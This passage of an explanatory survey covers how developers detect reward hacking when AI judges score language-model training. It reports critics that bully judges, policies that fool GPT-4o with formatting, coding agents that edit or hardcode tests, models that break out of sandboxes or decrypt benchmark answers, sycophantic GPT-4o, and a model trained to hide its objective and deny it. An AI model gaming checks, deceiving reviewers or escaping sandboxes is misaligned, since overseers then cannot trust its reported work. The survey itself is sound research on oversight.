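The critic also tried to sway the judge by means other than good arguments. It often pointed out real gaps in a solution, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques that used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward depended on the solution being rejected.

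In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The limit prevented this, but it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the policy reply to the critique raised accuracy to nearly that of the normal judge with a critic.

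It is unclear how far the result extends. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), also on mathematics, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They say a key difference is that the policy in the Wells experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues also tried two remedies without a critic. Asking the judge to compare two solutions made the policy exploit it sooner, and requiring numbered steps led to lower accuracy and a faster decline.

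### A judge that had the answer key

In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to work out whether an answer was correct. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure that occurred even though the judge was given the correct answer. The failure arose by accident while Su was training four small models with four different mixes of reward. In one of the 16 runs, the scores suddenly jumped after about 400 steps.

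In that run, the policy (Qwen3-4B) trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. Su also tested every policy on 150 questions from SimpleQA, a factual set not used in training, and GPT-4o graded those answers too. As an independent check, Su searched each answer for the reference answer or its main words.

| Policy on SimpleQA | Judge accepts | Contains the reference answer | Accepted answers without the reference |
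|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| After training on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |

These percentages correspond to 8 accepted answers before training, 1 of which did not contain the reference answer, and 47 after training, 40 of which did not contain it. If we take the word search as the gold label, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 1 in 138 (below 1%) to 40 in 140 (29%). The number of correct answers hardly changed, from 12 to 10. A word search can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but that could hardly explain 40 cases after training when there was only 1 before.

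Random variation in the grading does not explain the result either. Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times, and it accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them each time. The more likely cause was formatting. The policy had begun to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o add such formatting to the original model's answers without changing their content, approval rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. It remains unclear why the training curves showed approval of about 95% on SimpleQA when the final sample showed only 31.3%.

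Su replaced the judge's long instructions with five lines asking only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. But the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so its absence is weak evidence that the new instructions fixed it. Still, a word search found what GPT-4o had missed even though GPT-4o had been given the correct answer. This shows why a developer should check gold tasks with something simpler than another AI judge wherever possible.

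### Hidden tests

For computer programs, a set of tests usually serves as the answer key. Developers can let the policy see and run some of the tests and hide the rest. A program that solves the problem should pass both kinds, while one written only to pass the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. In a version of this method, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests and took their gold labels from the full set.

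*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested how well hidden tests catch cheating. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. The agents worked in a folder that made cheating easy, where they could read the visible tests, write the expected outputs straight into their programs, or edit the test file.

Three commercial agents produced 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. On review, seven were clear cases of cheating and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four, more than a quarter of the total, were false alarms: honest attempts that were too slow (three) or missed an unusual case (one). The hidden tests also missed some failures. Three programs by Anthropic's Claude Code used a shortcut that passed even the hidden tests, because the tests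 covered too few kinds of input. In a few other programs, the agents tried to cheat but failed even the visible tests, so a developer who examines only successful programs would miss these attempts.

An AI judge that read the code did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the researchers had only about a dozen cases, and they mostly reviewed programs that some check had already flagged, so they could have overlooked errors that every check missed. Contest problems are also short, and AI judges have found cheating much harder to spot in larger software projects, as the next kind of gold task shows.

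### Tasks that cannot be solved honestly

A developer can also give the policy a task with no correct solution. C in the approval formula is then zero, so approval equals the false-positive rate. Any pass is a failure of the judge, and the developer can identify it without inspecting the output.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from two existing sets of programming problems. They changed the tests to contradict the written description, for example by altering one expected output from 2 to 3, and instructed the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone. To confirm that the tasks drawn from real software projects were impossible, they ran the original correct solution and the unchanged code against the altered tests and dropped any task that either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one altered value and 3.4% of those with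 directly contradictory tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-project tasks with one altered value but only 2.9% of the equivalent contest problems. Some models edited the tests. Others made their programs recognise the test inputs, count how often a function had been called, or redefine equality so that any comparison succeeded. AI monitors caught 86–89% of this behaviour on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the software projects. In one case, a model justified the forbidden behaviour as "backward compatibility" with older code, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

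These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of cases when told only to implement the function and not to modify the tests, and in 1% when told to stop and report any faulty test. On the software projects, letting the model flag a task for a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. A developer who compares checkpoints must therefore give each one the same instructions.

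Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test is arguably what a user would want, even if the instructions forbid it. They also consider cheating on solvable problems more worrying. In their experiment, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5, wrote test answers into its program on just 0.7% of the problems with sound tests. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the figures suggest that impossible tasks show what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, a situation that may be rare in ordinary use.

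Developers now use such tasks to compare models before release. Anthropic included impossible programming problems in its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the online summary *Reward Hacking*, the model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. In November, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by breaking out of a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

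### Planted errors

The methods so far need outputs from the policy. A developer can also test the judge before training starts, by writing wrong outputs on purpose and counting how many the judge accepts. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write faulty solutions to 49 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and ran each problem's own tests on them. A faulty solution passed on the first attempt for nine problems. After two more rounds, in which the model could learn from the earlier failures, faulty solutions had passed for 14 problems.

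Rajan then looked at 134 published sets of results on the same benchmark. Models scored 14 percentage points higher on these 14 problems than on others that people had rated equally difficult. This suggests that real submissions also benefit from weak tests. But the 14 problems came from two software projects, which might be easier in ways the ratings do not capture.

Planted errors do not show by themselves which errors a policy will learn. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of empty or formulaic output that some AI judges mistake for correct answers to mathematics problems. Before training, they pasted each one under 471 problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it. They also measured how often the policy produced it. Multiplying the two gives the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded outputs of that kind at each training step:

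exposure = outputs per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of the outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A rarer pattern, at 0.3% of outputs, has an exposure of 0.7 even if it fools the judge 90% of the time, so training is likely to amplify the more common pattern sooner. In all 12 main runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six of them.

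The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did little to predict whether policies would exploit them. The six judges that Lyu and colleagues measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99% on the policy's own answers, yet policies exploited several of them. Of two related judges, policies exploited the more accurate one in all three of its runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in a single run. Ordinary answers rarely include outputs that exploit the judge, because the policy hardly ever produces such outputs before training has rewarded them.

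For the same reason, the researchers had to add the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Without this, only 19 of 174,760 outputs matched any of the patterns, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Their method therefore predicts which known weakness a policy will exploit first, provided that the policy already produces the pattern often enough, but it cannot predict the exploitation of a weakness that nobody thought to plant.

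Exploitation also occurred only when the policy trained on hard problems. On these, an accepted trick is often the only rewarded output in its group, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, most of the competing answers are correct and earn the same reward. Gold tasks may therefore miss the start of a failure if they are all easier than the questions where honest answers rarely succeed.

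### Gold tasks may not represent the others

The false-positive rate is measured on answers to gold tasks, but most tasks that need an AI judge have no answer key. A medical exam question has one right option, but a worried patient may need advice that weighs several risks. The judge might catch a wrong drug name far more easily than a misleading reassurance.

Training can widen this difference. Suppose the judge catches most errors on exam questions but few in open-ended advice. Training then discourages errors on exam questions and rewards polished errors in advice. If the false-positive rate stays at 10% on exam questions but rises from 40% to 70% on advice, gold tasks made up of exam questions won't reveal the increase. This can happen without the policy detecting that it is being tested. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a policy learned from ratings alone to treat a small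 group of users differently from everyone else.

The answer key for a gold task may cover only part of what matters. Kenton and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that good code must be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests, and that no program can check how easy it is to maintain. For such tasks they suggest replacing the answer key with a stronger held-out judge, but this brings back the risk that the held-out judge makes the same errors as the training judge.

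Developers can narrow the gap by writing gold tasks that look like ordinary requests. A doctor could take real patients' questions and determine the correct answer to one factual point in each, and the developers would check only that point. This check can't establish whether the tone or balance is right, but the policy answers in its usual style and length, so similar features could mislead the judge.

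### The policy may recognise a gold task

A capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave better. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall in sandbox-breaking from 39% to 3.1% may therefore reflect both real improvement and better recognition of the test, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

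A model may even find the answer key. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) summarises an incident that Anthropic reported from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model worked out which test it was taking, without being told, and decrypted the hidden answers. One such episode used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. These cases were rare, at 0.24% with a single agent and 0.87% with several working together. But an answer obtained this way counts as correct, so it inflates the measured accuracy in a way that can't be detected from the score. Keeping gold tasks private and storing the key where the policy can't access it reduces this risk.

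### The answer key may be wrong

Mistakes in the answer key can hide a failure or make one appear where there is none. For instance, a rule-based checker for mathematics may reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an analysis of one training set in which more than 38% of the answers that such a checker marked wrong were correct.

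Errors in the answer key matter more as the policy improves. Suppose the judge always accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the key mistakenly marks 5% of correct answers as wrong. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the key marks 25 of them as wrong, along with the 500 that really are wrong, and the judge's measured false-positive rate is 33%. If 900 are correct, the key marks 45 of them as wrong, along with only 100 that really are, and the measured rate is 50%. The developers would see the rate rise and suspect a concealed failure, although the judge had not changed and the policy had improved.

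The remedy is to have people re-examine the answers that the judge accepted and the key rejected. Lyu and colleagues compared their checker with a blind manual review of 200 outputs. The two disagreed on five outputs, all of them correct answers that lacked the required format.

Programming tests can be wrong in the same way. Rajan cites OpenAI's February 2026 announcement that 59.4% of the failed tasks it examined on SWE-bench Verified had flawed tests. Faulty tests can also encourage cheating. In nine of Gabor and colleagues' 154 problems, the tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid outputs. OpenAI's agent wrote test answers into its program on four of these nine problems and on about one of the other 145.

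Relying on an AI model to write better tests is risky. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 problems whose existing tests were weak, and 65 of the 105 new tests rejected the known correct solution. One test required a function to do the opposite of its purpose. An AI judge that read the tests had approved many of the faulty ones and rated 10 of the 11 problems as repaired. Discarding every test that rejected the correct solution left only three problems repaired. That number rose to nine when the model could try again after each discarded test.

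Running a new test on a known correct solution takes little effort and catches this kind of fault. To catch a test that is too lenient, developers also need to run it on solutions with planted errors, which it should reject. An answer key that has passed both checks can still be incomplete, and for open-ended work there may be no key to check. Developers then have to rely on qualified people to decide whether an answer is right.

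## What do expert audits add, and when are experts misled?

Expert audits can catch faults that nobody thought to list. Answer keys and hidden tests cover only what someone decided to check, and a held-out judge assesses only what developers ask it to. In an audit, qualified people closely review a sample of outputs, with enough time and tools to find errors, and they may object to anything. For example, a doctor who reads fifty answers about painkillers might notice that the newer ones agree with whatever the patient already believes, even if no rubric mentions this.

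### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

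Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the update with the old version, the small group of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced model designers who spent time talking to it worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so they had no figure to weigh against the good results, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

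The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of that kind. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The designers instead compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

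The account omits how many testers had doubts and how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. A single case in which the doubters were right can't establish how reliable such doubts are, so there is reason to test a doubt before acting on it.

### Turning a doubt into a test

Suppose a doctor says that the medical policy's newer answers seem too agreeable but can't say why. The developers could write 200 questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the patient says which answer they hope for, and count how often the medical advice changes between versions for the old and new checkpoints. A much higher count for the new checkpoint would confirm the doctor's suspicion. If the count doesn't rise, the doctor can check whether the questions capture what seemed wrong.

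*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simple version of this method. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to count its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

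When OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, the numbers did not seem alarming, and it found the cause only months later, after the habit had grown. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The reward for that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, and the habit had spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit. A more harmful habit, such as giving misleading reassurance, could spread in the same way.

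### How to run an audit

To compare the medical policy at steps 100 and 500, the developers might have both checkpoints answer the same 200 ordinary questions. They remove any labels, shuffle the answers, and divide them among doctors so that no doctor sees both answers to the same question. Otherwise, what a doctor learns from checking one answer would make errors in the other easier to spot.

The doctors should not know which checkpoint wrote an answer or how the training judge scored it, because this knowledge can change their verdict. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) surveyed software reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, a code change that had passed its automatic tests. For all eight types of change, more reviewers gave a lower rating than a higher one when AI had written the code. Blinding is rarely perfect, though, since a doctor may guess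 the checkpoint from an answer's length or style.

Each doctor needs enough time, access to medical references, and any patient record that the policy could see. It helps to ask the doctor what is wrong with the answer before showing the rubric, because a checklist draws attention to the faults it names. The doctor also writes a reason for every verdict, so that the developers can group similar faults and spot verdicts that rest on taste or a misreading.

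A second doctor then reviews some of the answers, perhaps a fifth, without seeing the first doctor's verdicts. Their disagreements give a rough idea of how noisy the verdicts are. If reviewers mistake correct answers for wrong ones and wrong answers for correct ones at the same rate e, and w is the true share of wrong answers, they will mark

e + w (1 − 2e)

of the answers as wrong. With e = 0.1, a real increase of 10 percentage points in wrong answers would appear as 8. Noise of this kind makes a decline look smaller than it is.

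Two doctors, like two AI judges, may miss the same error. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that human oversight, like any other check, has to be shown to be reliable. Developers can test the doctors' reliability by mixing answers already known to be correct or wrong into the set the doctors review.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study of AI-written code by the model evaluation organisation METR, used much of this design. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told their source. They gave reasons for their decisions, stated their confidence and recorded the time they took. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers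 accepted only 68% of these, so an expert's rejection does not always mean that a change has a serious fault.

Finally, the developers use the experts' verdicts as an answer key to estimate the training judge's false-positive rate at steps 100 and 500.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes. METR divided each acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human-written changes, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, five models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

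The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. The test score rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without working properly. The newer model's errors may have been harder for the tests to catch, or the increase may have come from the larger number of changes that passed.

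If models were learning to satisfy tests at the expense of quality, test scores should rise faster than the maintainers' scores. They did, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference was only weakly significant. It was smaller and not significant when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time. Both scores improved, so this was not a concealed failure. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

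A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, whereas the original developers needed 1.3 hours for a typical task in the set.

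Most of these faults were easy to see, and the tests missed them because none checked documentation or readability. In both studies, the models also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would. The gap between test results and expert judgments is therefore mostly evidence that the tests covered too little, and only weak evidence that the models had learned to deceive a reviewer.

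### Anthropic's auditing game

Reading a model's outputs can reveal a strange habit but not its cause. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find the cause of a habit that a model had learned to conceal. The habit was a general form of reward hacking, in which the model did whatever it had read that reward models give high scores to.

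The researchers at Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 errors made by reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five as well, along with new ones described in a prompt, which suggests that it had learned a general rule. Further training taught it to deny exploiting the errors when questioned.

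Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Some could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret.

| Team | Access | Found the cause? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
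| 3 | Model weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the main collection of text they received. Team 1 needed only one researcher, who searched for features that became active when the model read about an AI with worrying behaviour. Team 3 made the model continue a text that began like a private note about what to avoid mentioning. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team words to search for in the data. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the trained habits. It could not rule out that the developers had trained each oddity directly, which the training data would have disproved.

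The teams differed in size and background, and only Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, so the game is weak evidence about which tool works best. The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, because the documents stated the errors. There are no such documents when a policy learns to exploit a judge through ordinary rewards. But auditors who work for the developer can inspect the rewards directly, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins.

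Questioning the model is a poor substitute for this access. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an open one and tried two ways of getting it to reveal the habit. Both worked at first, but almost always failed once they had trained the model to conceal the habit.

AI agents can now do some of this auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. They had also used the game to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high.

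*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, although a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The extra tools helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour than with models trained on documents about it, and training on examples is closer to ordinary training.

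Faults that a model does not hide are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent examined five models. They flagged as saboteurs all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and neither of the two harmless ones.

### When experts are misled

The simplest reason evaluators miss errors is lack of time. Wen and colleagues, for example, gave evaluators three minutes to check an argument about a long text. Experts can also miss errors that an AI system presents convincingly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points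 but only 29% of those off by two. Even when they objected, they rarely changed their own ratings.

Some work is too hard for reviewers to follow. Kirchner and colleagues trained a mathematics policy only for correct answers, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. A reviewer who must accept or reject such a solution can only guess. Developers should let reviewers answer "cannot check" and track how often they do, because an increase between checkpoints is itself a warning sign.

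Reviewers are also much less useful outside their own field. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave difficult questions to more than 420 people recruited online. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, the majority answer was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the small model GPT-5-mini. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions, people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. The participants were not experts, but a heart specialist checking a claim about a rare skin disease may be in much the same position. Developers should match each question to a reviewer who knows the subject.

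Experts may also approve work without checking what matters most about it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 AI-written changes that were meant to make programs faster and that maintainers had accepted. Only 18 met its standard for a real improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Many of the accepted changes came with new tests, but in 17 of 28 cases these tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that anything had improved. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) also found accepted changes that had introduced security warnings without any visible discussion. Past expert approval is therefore a poor gold label unless there is a record of what the experts checked.

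### What AI-written critiques add

An AI model can read each output before the expert does and point out possible errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had removed information from a paper. An expert who uses AI critiques should therefore look especially for missing information, such as a medical answer's failure to ask about kidney disease. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much extra checking the pooled critiques would require.

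How many errors an audit finds depends heavily on the reviewer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, but two open models built for reviewing papers found almost none, even in machine learning, their own field.

Errors that arise in ordinary work may be harder to catch than planted ones. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written code changes that had all passed a benchmark's tests. By stricter standards, 55 were wrong. At their high effort setting, the models accepted 45% to 51% of the wrong changes. Some of the 55 may not be wrong, because for 32 of them the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

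The same models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews, and most of their rejections of wrong changes named the actual defect. An objection from such a reviewer is therefore worth an expert's time, but its approval is weak evidence that a change is correct. Other AI-written material needs more checking. In *Copilot or Culprit* (2026), a study of bug reports, maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-written instructions for reproducing a bug and 5.1% of the others, though the sample included only 34 AI-written instructions.

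AI and human reviewers also notice different things. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave its authors and reviewers AI reviews alongside the human ones. In the survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human reviews made points that could come only from years of experience.

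The way developers present an AI's help can determine whether it makes human checkers more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, using only those an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing people just the web results and quotations the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached about 86% where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

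With practice, raters became more accurate unaided, and by a later round the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues found a related limit when they showed people an AI's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

Audits are meant to catch errors that AI judges miss, so AI help that works only when the AI is right is of limited use. It makes sense for the doctor to write a verdict first, then read the AI's objections and their sources, and record any change of mind. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which deciding before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it.

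### What an audit costs

Most of the cost is expert time. If a doctor needs ten minutes for each of the 400 medical answers, the first reviews take about 67 hours, and a second review of one answer in five adds 13. An AI review costs far less. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a code review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 9 cents on average, and one by Haiku 5.5 cost less than half a cent.

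Developers can't audit every checkpoint at this price. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Experts are therefore best used before a release, when cheaper checks disagree, or when a tester has a doubt that nobody can explain. (A later section covers how many outputs to audit.)

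AI agents can widen the search, but people still have to judge what they find. One of Anthropic's auditing agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. It did so by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

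## Can a hidden failure be noticed without a better judge?

Expert audits are too expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, and some developers have no stronger judge or answer key. They still have the policy and a record of its answers and scores. But Moya and colleagues proved that the record alone cannot reveal errors the judge accepted, so every method of detecting them has to add an assumption.

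Researchers have based detection methods on at least four assumptions: that the rubric describes a good answer, that exploiting a judge leaves a visible pattern, that a good answer stays good when its layout changes, and that cheating takes less effort than doing the task. Each method will miss failures for which its assumption is false.

### The policy's own probabilities

In training, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy was given only the question, while the judge was also given a rubric. For their measurement, the researchers added the rubric to the policy's instructions and had the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write each answer with and without the rubric.

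A language model gives every token a probability. Let ℓ be the average logarithm of these probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. The self-internalization gap is

gap = average of [ ℓ(answer, given the question) − ℓ(answer, given the question and the rubric) ].

The gap is normally negative, because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote these answers. Suppose ℓ averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it. The gap is then −0.5, so a typical token is about 61% as likely without the rubric as with it. If the gap shrinks to −0.2 by a later checkpoint, a typical token is about 82% as likely. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it writes with it.

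When the gap stops closing, the policy has probably stopped improving by the rubric's standard. This could mean either graceful degradation or a concealed failure, so developers have to compare the gap with the training reward. If the reward keeps rising after that point, the judge is probably rewarding something else.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the gap against their panel of three leading AI judges. In each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise through most of training will be highly correlated, so the timing is better evidence. With the weak training judge, the gap came closest to zero midway through training and then levelled off or widened. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the last checkpoint. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

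For the two weak-judge runs, the researchers ruled out the possibility that the gap closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the closing gap either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The gap worked as a signal for when to stop training medical policies of three sizes. Choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. Both losses are small, so in these runs the gap was more useful as a warning than as a way to preserve quality.

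The method also inherits every fault in the rubric. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel mostly preferred the original policy when it graded without the rubric. A developer relying on the gap would have concluded that training was still going well.

### Reading the training logs

A person or an AI agent can look through the logged answers for habits that spread during training. It is hard to test how well this works, because nobody knows exactly when an ordinary policy began to exploit its judge. The planted biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues used, described earlier, get around this. In their training environment, CHERRL, the size of the bias is known:

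training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it does not. The ordinary score stands in for true quality, although it contains whatever biases that judge already had. The four features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid layout in three parts. The researchers tried each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks about following instructions.

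They dated the onset of hacking by tracking the average difference between the training reward and the ordinary score, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. The onset is the first step at which both exceed their thresholds, such as 0.10 and 20%. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common onset. The table also gives the earliest and latest onsets, and the estimates of an AI agent that read the logs.

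| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Onset step (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
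| Warm closing phrases | VerInstruct | No hacking | Not evaluated |
| Three-part layout | HealthBench | No hacking | Not evaluated |

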